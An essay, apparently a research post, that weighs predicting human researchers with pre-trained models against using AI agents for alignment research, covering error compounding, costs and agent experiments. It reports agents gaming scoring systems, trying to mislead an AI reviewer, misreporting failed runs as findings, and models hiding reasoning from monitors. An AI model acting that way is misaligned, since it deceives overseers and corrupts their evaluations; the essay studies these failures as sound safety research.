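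The scores also varied a lot between kinds of research. The lowest score with records was 0.62, for reinforcement learning on programming tasks, though Claude had only 34 records to learn from there. Alignment researchers especially need to predict the effects of reinforcement learning, since companies use it to train their most capable models. They also want to predict rare and hidden behaviour, such as whether a model deceives people when it thinks nobody is watching. Such behaviour may be harder to predict than an average test score.

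### Ten guesses in a row

Wang and colleagues used predictions to choose which experiments to run. A predicted research programme has to use them in place of the experiments, so every result becomes the basis for the next step. Suppose that a programme has ten steps, that each depends on the result of an experiment, and that the model guesses each result correctly 80% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

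0.8^10 ≈ 11%

| Accuracy per experiment | All ten right | Average number right before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 7.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.5 |

The model would need an accuracy of about 93% to have an even chance of getting all ten right. The 64% in the first row is the score Wen and colleagues' system got on unpublished ideas. That system chose between two ideas, which is a different task from predicting a typical result in a research programme. Many results are easy to foresee, but a model is least likely to predict the surprising ones, which are often the most important.

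The calculation assumes that the model always writes the most likely result, but a predictive model normally samples at random from the possible results. If it gives one result an 80% chance and another 20%, and these probabilities are accurate, its sample will match the real result with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The chance of ten such matches in a row is about 2%. Users could make the model choose likely words more often, but the most likely next word doesn't always lead to the most likely experimental result.

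In practice, mistakes may do less damage than this, because some results hardly affect the next step and careful researchers test important claims in several ways. But mistakes are also hard to spot. If the model wrongly predicts that a training method removes deception, the predicted researchers will refine the method, explain why it works and recommend it. The text may show no sign of the mistake, because the model has correctly predicted how people would respond to that result.

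An AI agent that can run code has less of this problem. If it wrongly predicts that an experiment will succeed, it loses the time the experiment took, but it then sees the real result and changes its plan, so its later work doesn't build on the mistake.

At 80% accuracy, two of the ten guesses will be wrong on average. Users of a predictor could catch these errors by running the experiments in order and, whenever a result differs from the prediction, writing a new prompt that includes the real result. This would take about three prompts in total and make the predicted programme much more reliable, but the experiments would take as long as they do in ordinary research. The method would save the time people spend thinking between experiments, which helps most when the experiments are quick and the ideas are hard. Each new prompt would also add simulation risk.

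### Can readers check the research afterwards?

Some alignment research relies on proofs rather than experiments, and readers can check whether a predicted proof is valid without knowing how the model produced it. This makes a low success rate much less of a problem. If each attempt has an 11% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 is right is about 97%, and a computer can identify which one.

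Checking also protects against a hidden malign AI. Users could write the theorem themselves, have software check the proof and never read the rest of the text, which would leave a malign author very little opportunity to manipulate them. But then it hardly matters whether the author is human, so users could ask an AI agent for the proof and check it the same way, without describing a world of wrecked chip factories. Proofs avoid the objection about guessed experiments, but they are also the kind of research for which the proposal has the least advantage.

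A correct proof can also be irrelevant. A theorem might show that an AI system with certain properties will never resist being switched off, but finding out whether a real neural network has those properties usually takes experiments.

Conceptual arguments are harder to check than proofs. Suppose a predicted paper argues that a popular training method will teach AI systems to hide their mistakes. Readers can look for gaps in the reasoning and check whether it fits what they know about existing systems. They may learn something even if the conclusion is wrong. But no software can confirm the argument, and a malign author could choose an argument with a flaw that people tend to miss. The author's identity therefore matters a lot, and predicting humans could have an advantage over asking an agent. Conceptual work also requires few guesses about experiments, which makes it the most promising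 use of the method.

Users could also ask for a research plan instead of a finished paper. The prompt might end with the title of a grant application, in which the predicted researchers describe a problem, explain why other approaches have failed and propose an experiment. The model would not have to predict the experiment's result. Real researchers could run the experiment, perhaps after using a system like Wen and colleagues' to choose among several plans. A plan dated 2037 would still depend on predicted results from the previous ten years, so this works best for plans dated in the near future.

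## How much ability is lost by using a model only to predict humans?

A company with a powerful pre-trained model can use it only to predict human researchers, or train it further to do the research itself. In early 2023, there were good reasons to expect little difference in ability between the two. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that companies' training after pre-training mostly targeted abilities the model already had, so a careful prompt could also elicit them. They also thought a human researcher might be easier to prompt for than the helpful, harmless and honest assistant that companies were trying to produce.

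Predicted people can make long-term plans as agents can, at least up to the limit of human ability. But a predictor must also choose how to use its own computation, and the people it predicts can't do that for it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a good predictor to learn to do this anyway. For example, a model predicting tomorrow's posts on the Alignment Forum can't work out everything happening in the world, so it has to concentrate on the few things that affect the posts.

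A footnote limits the argument. If something displaced the usual recipe of pre-training followed by fine-tuning, they wrote, "all bets are off".

### Wording and human ways of working

Hubinger and colleagues admit that a predictor wastes some of its capacity on details such as synonyms, grammar and formatting. The reason lies in the formula for pre-training loss, the prediction error that pre-training reduces:

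loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Every token counts equally. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens contains one word that reveals whether an experiment worked. Raising the probability of that word from 50% to 90% lowers the loss by about 0.0006. Raising the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by a thousandth of its value lowers the loss by 0.001, even if the model has only become better at predicting style.

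Hubinger and colleagues expect this handicap to be small. Style is easier to learn than the events behind a text, so as a model improves, it should devote more of its capacity to the events. Users can also specify the format and the author's voice in the prompt, so the model has less to guess. Reinforcement learning can avoid the handicap more directly, because a reward for solving a problem need not depend on which synonyms the model chooses.

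They are more worried about how a predicted human would divide up a problem. Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, because the steps give the model more computation and make it more likely to predict a good reasoner. The proposal requires this reasoner to be human, since the best reasoner might otherwise be an AI. But a human would choose steps that suit humans, and these may not be the steps that most help the model.

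For example, a human might divide a problem into five steps, the last of which relies on visual intuition. If the model has a 90% chance of getting each of the first four right and a 50% chance on the fifth, it solves the problem 33% of the time. If ten tedious checks could replace the fifth step, and the model got each one right 98% of the time, it would solve the problem 54% of the time, but a human would rarely work that way. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for using whichever division works for it, while a model trained only to predict humans will tend to use the division a human would.

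Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem and suggest two partial remedies. Users could describe researchers whose strengths resemble the model's, but the model might then give more weight to the possibility that these researchers are AIs. Users could also describe researchers whose explicit task is to divide the problem up for an AI, but this implies that their world contains AI. A third possibility is to describe an institute that gives small written tasks to hundreds of assistants, none of whom sees the whole problem. This description avoids mentioning AI, but such an institute is unusual, and each unusual detail makes the imagined world less likely.

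A model that predicts a human will claim to be human when asked. That hardly matters for a research survey, but it is a serious defect in a commercial assistant. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or using a second model to rewrite the first one's answers. They warn that the prompts needed for this may be strange enough to bring back the risk of predicting an AI.

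### How much of a model's ability now comes from later training?

The claim that pre-training uses nearly all the computing power now looks outdated, although public figures are scarce. In June 2025, the chip and AI analysis firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with spending on pre-training. By January 2026, two of its analysts, Kourabi and Patel (2026), attributed major gains in ability to more reinforcement learning.

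In the clearest case of a reversal, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied, a marketing agency, also asserts that the leading AI companies now spend more on later training than on pre-training, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

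Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether one counts operations or money. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because the model spends much of it writing attempts one token at a time. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that pre-training achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20%. At the middle of both ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If reinforcement learning made up 20% of the operations, it would account for a third of the cost.

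Spending doesn't reveal how much ability a company gets in return. For that, we can compare models with similar pre-training. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer points out that pre-training loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

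| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, as a geometric average. For GPT-4.5 the figure is about 42%. With this improvement, GPT-4.5 gained 10 index points over GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 with almost no improvement in pre-training loss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 over three successive versions with nearly equal losses.

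*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. However, o3 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a predictor could do some of this reasoning by predicting a person who thinks on paper, so it might lose fewer than 22 points. But GPT-4o had also been trained further as an assistant, so a purely pre-trained model might start lower than 127.

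OpenAI's progress followed the same pattern for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and the move to models that reason before answering. Pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3.

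Pre-training is still important. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training supplies a model's knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Both descriptions fit the first half of the 2023 argument, that most of what a model can do depends on prediction. The second half, that a prompt is enough to bring out that ability, needs separate evidence.

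### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't add reasoning ability comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares pre-trained models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where software gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each model got k attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if at least one attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k.

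The models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the pre-trained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a pre-trained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the version with reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that half the problems on a test are of type A and half are of type B. The pre-trained model solves A on 20% of attempts and B on 1%. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 80% but lowers its success rate on B to zero, because the model has learned to use only the methods that usually earn a reward.

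| Attempts per problem | Solved by the pre-trained model | Solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 40% |
| 128 | 86% | 50% |

Lucky guesses could inflate a model's score when it gets many attempts at each problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to some of the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, they looked at problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. The pre-trained model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, with at least one validly reasoned attempt for 23. They also found the pre-trained models already gave reasonable probabilities to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

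These results support the 2023 guess that later training selects among existing abilities. But the models were small by current standards, and the mathematics problems came from school, university and competition tests. Yue and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning might still add abilities if developers did much more of it and let models act over several steps in an environment. Companies have since been doing something close to this.

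However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in the right order can take a model beyond what its pre-trained version can do. To see why order might matter, suppose a hard problem requires two tricks, and the pre-trained model uses each in only one of every thousand attempts. It would use both in only one of every million attempts, so training on the hard problem directly would almost never produce a reward. If easier problems first teach the model to use each trick half the time, it will solve the hard problem on a quarter of its attempts.

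A researcher at Epoch AI takes a position between the two, agreeing that for tasks a model can solve at all, using more computation to answer is often a more efficient way to improve than more reinforcement learning. But the researcher also thinks that more reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that the model couldn't do before, however much computation it used to answer.

Part of this dispute is about what "ability" means. A model that needs a million attempts has the ability in some sense, but nobody can use that ability without a way to recognise the right answer. Pass@k measures usable ability only if software can pick out the successes, and no software can do this for a survey of alignment research. If 1% of predicted surveys are excellent, 128 attempts will produce one or two excellent surveys on average, and someone has to read all 128 to find them. If each survey also has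 an independent 0.1% chance of being manipulative, there is a 12% chance that at least one is. For most alignment research, the first attempt or the first few matter most, and reinforcement learning had the advantage on these even in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

However, the lack of a checker also makes it harder to reward a model for good alignment research. SemiAnalysis reported that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, the model improved most in fields with checkable answers. A predictor's disadvantage should therefore be largest in programming and mathematics, and smaller in conceptual arguments about alignment. The size of this difference depends on whether habits a model learns from mathematics, such as checking its own steps, carry over to arguments that nobody can score.

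### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Better pre-training could also reduce the handicap of human-style steps. OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower pre-training loss are better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models that are better at predicting text are also better at unwritten reasoning.

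A model that can do more of its thinking before it writes depends less on the steps a human would write down. It could work out an answer by any method and then predict how a human researcher would explain it. This supports the view that prediction itself teaches reasoning, and it means the next generation of predictors may lose less ability by imitating humans than those of 2023 did.

But users of the method need to know whom the model is predicting. Written steps offer some evidence, for instance if a supposed researcher in 2030 starts to plan how the survey will affect its readers. If the model does this planning internally, the survey may show no trace of it. Better internal reasoning therefore makes a predictor more useful but also makes its queries harder to check.

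### Could a predictor have reinforcement learning too?

The proposal doesn't rule out all reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues count some of it as another way to condition a model, provided that training includes a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model's predictions. With the standard form of this penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

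where x is a possible answer, r(x) is its reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). With β at 0.1, this is a factor of about 22,000. A correct answer that started with a 1% chance ends up with a 99.6% chance, while one that started at one in a billion still has only about a 0.002% chance.

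This kind of training does not change the relative probabilities of two correct answers. As β gets smaller, the trained model's predictions approach those of the pre-trained model conditional on the answer being correct. A developer could in principle get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning and still have a predictor.

The difficulty is that "the answer is correct" says nothing about who wrote it. Suppose the pre-trained model assigns a 99% chance to a human author and 1% to an AI. If the human would solve the problem 1% of the time and the AI 50% of the time, then among correct answers the AI's share is

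0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

Rewarding good research can therefore lead the model to predict the AI authors that the prompt was supposed to exclude. The effect is stronger on harder problems, because rewarding work that humans almost never manage mostly rewards predicting a non-human author. Developers could also reward answers for sounding human, but that teaches the model to imitate human style and may still leave it predicting an AI author.

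Real training may also depart from the formula. Yue and colleagues describe the penalty as optional, and without it the result may not resemble any condition on the original predictions. Hubinger and colleagues said in 2023 that nobody understood when reinforcement learning from human feedback amounts to conditioning and when it does something more complicated. That uncertainty matters more now that developers use much more reinforcement learning.

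Another option is to let an agent solve problems and then train the predictor on its solutions. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training, called distillation, can teach a smaller model new ways of reasoning. But the predictor would learn them as part of predicting what an AI writes, and a prompt about an AI-free world rules out AI writing.

### Waiting for a larger model

If careful prediction brings out less of a model's ability than other training does, a predictor needs better pre-training to be equally useful. This was the main disagreement in the comments on Hudson's 2024 post. The sceptical commenter argued that prediction would do better than ordinary methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and fine-tuning on examples, only if models generalised almost exactly as the theory of predictive models describes. The commenter also thought it quite unlikely that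 predictions based on conditions humans can understand would be competitive.

The commenter gave two further reasons to expect a loss. Useful models probably need to understand, at least to some extent, that they are AIs, which conflicts with predicting a human. A model might also detect that an AI is writing the text and drop to the level of GPT-3.5, because weak writing is the accurate prediction if most of the AI writing in its training data came from weak models.

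Hudson agreed with most of these criticisms about the models of 2024, but was thinking of the larger models that companies would build anyway. Those models would bring new dangers, such as predicting observations that somebody had manipulated, or making predictions that change events. Reinforcement learning would also become riskier, because a more capable model is more likely to be able to behave well in training while pursuing another goal. Hudson wanted people to study these dangers for any use of predictive models, and thought that success might make safe alignment research possible.

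In the commenter's example, developers who insist on prediction wait for GPT-8 to get the tenfold speed-up that a fully trained GPT-6 already offers. They would also all have to agree to hold back. The commenter did see some value in the underlying idea. If models still behave somewhat like conditioned predictors after reinforcement learning, developers might be able to adjust their training to make it safer, which would improve ordinary methods rather than replace them.

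The figures for OpenAI's models allow a very rough estimate of how long it would take to make up o3's 22 points through pre-training alone. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, 22 points would require lowering the loss by about 0.062. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. The reduction would have taken nearly three years at the old pace and would take about five months at the new one.

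This estimate relies on a single pair of models and assumes that index points stay equally hard to gain, which they may not. Companies have also expanded reinforcement learning since o3, so the gap to make up is probably larger. The recent acceleration is uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the measurements explain the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text for them. Still, the change of pace shows that how much is lost by waiting depends on whether pre-training or reinforcement learning is improving faster.

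Hudson's post gives another reason to expect a shorter wait. An agent that chooses actions by their consequences must be able to predict those consequences, so developers might be able to extract a predictor from it. On this view, superhuman predictors and superhuman agents would arrive at about the same time. But an agent that predicts well whether its own code will run may be no better at predicting what a group of people would write after an earthquake in 2027.

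The commenter's argument requires that people can use the fully trained GPT-6 safely enough to benefit from its research. If they can't, they don't get the tenfold speed-up and have no reason to prefer GPT-6 to waiting. The argument also requires that GPT-8 is more dangerous as a predictor than GPT-6 is after heavy reinforcement learning. Hudson must assume that larger models will arrive before agents built from smaller ones have either solved the alignment problem or caused a disaster. Even if GPT-8 exists anyway, its owner can train it as an agent too. Prediction then has the same disadvantage at a higher level of ability, so it must also be safer by enough to make up for the lost ability.

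Recent evidence supports Hudson's expectation of better models but doesn't make it certain. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits for pre-training loss and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such limits would delay better predictors but leave companies free to do more reinforcement learning on the models they have. Kaplan warns that companies would do this, and that it could be more dangerous than better pre-training. The commenter ranks the two the other way around.

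The OpenAI study gives some support to both rankings. Wang, Low and colleagues found that better pre-training makes models better at reasoning without showing it, which supports the commenter's fear of larger models. They also found that reinforcement learning can help a model control what its written reasoning shows, so a smaller model with more of this training could also be hard to monitor.

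## How do speed and cost compare with AI agents doing the research?

Suppose a company already has a good predictor and wants it to write out everything a researcher thinks during a year of work. A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year. If the model writes 10,000 tokens for each of those hours, the total is

2,000 × 10,000 = 20 million tokens

At $10 per million tokens, the year costs $200. A person working at this rate thinks about 2.8 tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is 36 times as fast and finishes the year in 56 hours.

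The best models cost more than $10 per million tokens. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and double that to run it 2.5 times as fast. The table assumes a standard speed of 100 tokens a second.

| Price used | Per million tokens | Researcher-year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple assumption | $10 | $200 | 56 hours |
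| Fable 5.2 | $40 | $800 | 56 hours |
| Fable 5.2, fast | $80 | $1,600 | 22 hours |
| A real cryptography project | $100 | $2,000 | |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes a project that produced a billion output tokens for roughly $100,000. That total presumably includes the cost of the text the model had to read, which the other rows leave out. Reading can cost more than writing. If the model writes the year in 1,000 sessions and starts each one by reading 200,000 tokens of notes, the reading adds $1,600 to the $800 for writing, at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens.

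These are prices for agents and assistants, but a predictor of the same size should cost about the same to run. The least certain assumption is the 10,000 tokens an hour, which is about 125 words a minute, a little slower than normal speech. Researchers also think in pictures and half-formed ideas, which may take many words to replace. At 100,000 tokens an hour, the year would cost $8,000 and take 23 days.

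Even that is cheap compared with paying a person. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced alignment researchers $150 an hour, which comes to $300,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit of their method at roughly what a highly capable group could do in five years. For a group of 20, that is 100 researcher-years, which would cost $80,000 at $800 each, compared with $30 million to pay the real people. The model would finish in about 12 days if it wrote all 20 people's thoughts in parallel.

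### Asking only for the finished paper

Users could ask for only the final paper, without the year of thinking that leads to it. A 20,000-token paper costs 80 cents at Fable 5.2's price and takes a little over three minutes to generate.

The model then has to do the research without writing it down. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the prompt shows a researcher starting a project, and the model must predict the outcome a year later, including what happened during the year that nobody observed. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so a short answer gives it about a thousandth of the computation it would use to write out the research. That may be enough, since predicting a result doesn't always require simulating every step. But the model is unlikely to work out a difficult theory in three minutes if it takes people a year of reasoning.

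Writing out the reasoning creates a safety problem, because the model has to keep predicting a human at every step. Suppose the model has a 1 in 100 million chance at each token of switching from predicting a human to predicting an AI. The chance of a switch is then 0.02% over the finished paper and 18% over a year of written-out reasoning. The longer text also gives users more chances to notice the switch, if they have time to read it.

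### Agents are just as cheap

An AI agent that runs on the same model as the predictor costs the same per token and writes just as fast. A company can also run thousands of copies of it. Prediction is therefore no cheaper or faster than using agents, though it is far cheaper and faster than unaided human research. The comparison with agents depends on how much good research each token produces, which reinforcement learning tends to improve, and on access to experiments.

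Experiments also limit how much fast thinking can help. If researchers spend half of their year thinking and half waiting for experiments, making the thinking 36 times as fast only shortens the year to

0.5 + 0.5/36 ≈ 0.51 years

A predictor can avoid waiting for experiments only by guessing their results. Agents have to wait, although they can run many experiments at once. If each experiment takes two weeks and depends on the one before, an agent can run at most 26 in a year.

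### Mathematics and cryptography

The largest known research effort by agents was on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution in 88 hours, which is 880,000 hours of agent time, or 440 working years. If every agent had written 100 tokens a second continuously, they would have produced about 16,000 researcher-years of written thought, for almost $13 million at Fable 5.2's price. The real total was probably lower, because agents spend some time waiting for software to run. People may also have supplied part of the idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

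Smaller projects give a better idea of the cost. In July 2026, Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. A team of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and test the attack, which halves the scheme's effective key size. The person supervising them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked.

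The billion-token project improved an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. By the measure above, a billion tokens is 50 researcher-years of thought, which the agents produced in about a week. Human experts might have needed much less than 50 years, though nobody knows how long. Agents can use many more words than people and still cost less.

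This project also shows a possible drawback of predicting humans. At first Claude wouldn't seriously attempt the problem, and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its type. The supervising researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. Many human experts might have thought the same and chosen to work on something else, and an accurate prediction of them would have included that choice.

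### Agents doing alignment research

The experiments closest to the proposal's purpose are two from Anthropic and its research fellows. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. People may face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

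PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained with the weak model's help, and "ceiling" is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or about $22 per agent-hour. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour would cost $16,800, so the agents got a much better result for about the same money.

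The comparison favors the agents in some ways. They could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so they could tune their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another top idea failed on programming. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge for the method to use.

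The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept whichever run happened to score best. On the programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely low.

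Agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, and a predicted team with the same expectations would probably have skipped them. In preliminary runs, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also had Claude write many specific ideas before any experiments began. Agents that worked from these ideas did much worse than agents that developed their own as they went, partly because many ideas that seemed sound failed when tested. A predictor that writes a research plan without running any experiments has the same problem.

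### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the trained model was then tested for the bad behaviour and for general ability. The agents never saw the test questions.

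The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for flattery and the highest was for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. All ten also improved results on another test that the agents had not been told about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Model use cost about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the price of the chips. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

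Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. This unfairness is informative for our question because a predictor that writes a proposal without running experiments is in the same position as the researchers, while an agent with a chip and a scoring system is in the same position as the agents.

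Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So even a perfect prediction of these 28 people's ideas would not have measurably improved the agents' work. This is weaker evidence about what an exceptional group could propose after five years, which the proposal hopes to predict. The agents' methods weren't especially original either. On flattery, 98% of them used one published technique.

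In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. The best dataset contained about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure. But Sonnet 5 could tune the data to the same audit used to score it, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

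Cheating was rarer than in the earlier experiment. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a winning method. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by luck. In eight cases the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. Preventing cheating takes extra work, such as isolating the test data and monitoring every run, that would not be needed for a predictor with no tools.

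These successes all depended on a score that software could calculate quickly. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, which would make each experiment much slower. They suggest training a model to forecast which methods will work, so that agents would still run experiments, but only on the most promising methods.

### Research without a score

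Agents look weaker when people judge their work by professional standards. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in that October round met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. They count this as failure because Epoch would reject or revise any such work from an employee.

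Running experiments only helps a researcher who can recognise when one is flawed. In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

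Prediction might do better here, because a model that accurately predicted a good Epoch researcher's work would also predict the researcher's judgement about which findings matter. However, Hong's results don't show that it would, because the same weaknesses might come from the underlying model and not from its training as an agent. Epoch also ran its tasks over a few weeks when AI was improving rapidly. By October, Fable 5.1 could make basic charts well enough for Epoch to drop that task from the test and partly automate it.

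### What does checking cost?

Somebody has to find out whether the research is right, whoever or whatever wrote it. If g is the cost of producing one attempt, c is the cost of checking it and p is the chance that it is good, the average cost of a good result is

(g + c) / p

Suppose a predicted researcher-year costs $800, a specialist needs 80 hours at $150 an hour to check the resulting paper, and one paper in ten is good. Each good paper then costs $128,000. Making the predictions free would reduce this only to $120,000, while doubling the share of good papers would halve it. If software could check each paper for almost nothing, a good paper would cost about $80,000 even if only one in 100 were good.

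Reading all of the predicted thinking would cost even more. At 250 words a minute, 20 million tokens take about 1,000 hours to read, or half a working year. That would cost $150,000, compared with $800 to produce the text.

The formula assumes that checkers can always recognise a good result, but in cryptography the effort this takes varies a lot. People can test an attack like the one on HAWK fairly easily, by choosing a secret key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so people had to follow the argument. The agents found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At 160 hours each and $150 an hour, their time would be worth $48,000, about half the cost of the discovery. Anthropic notes that the researchers were not experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker.

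In mathematics, software can remove this bottleneck. When Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a draft of the proof in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 21 working years to read at ten minutes a page. Alpöge also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that version passed within hours, according to *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026). *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports a similar case, involving a problem about the mathematics behind particle physics. Physicists chosen by OpenAI approved the Lean version of that proof while the 1,147-page written version was still unpublished. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does.

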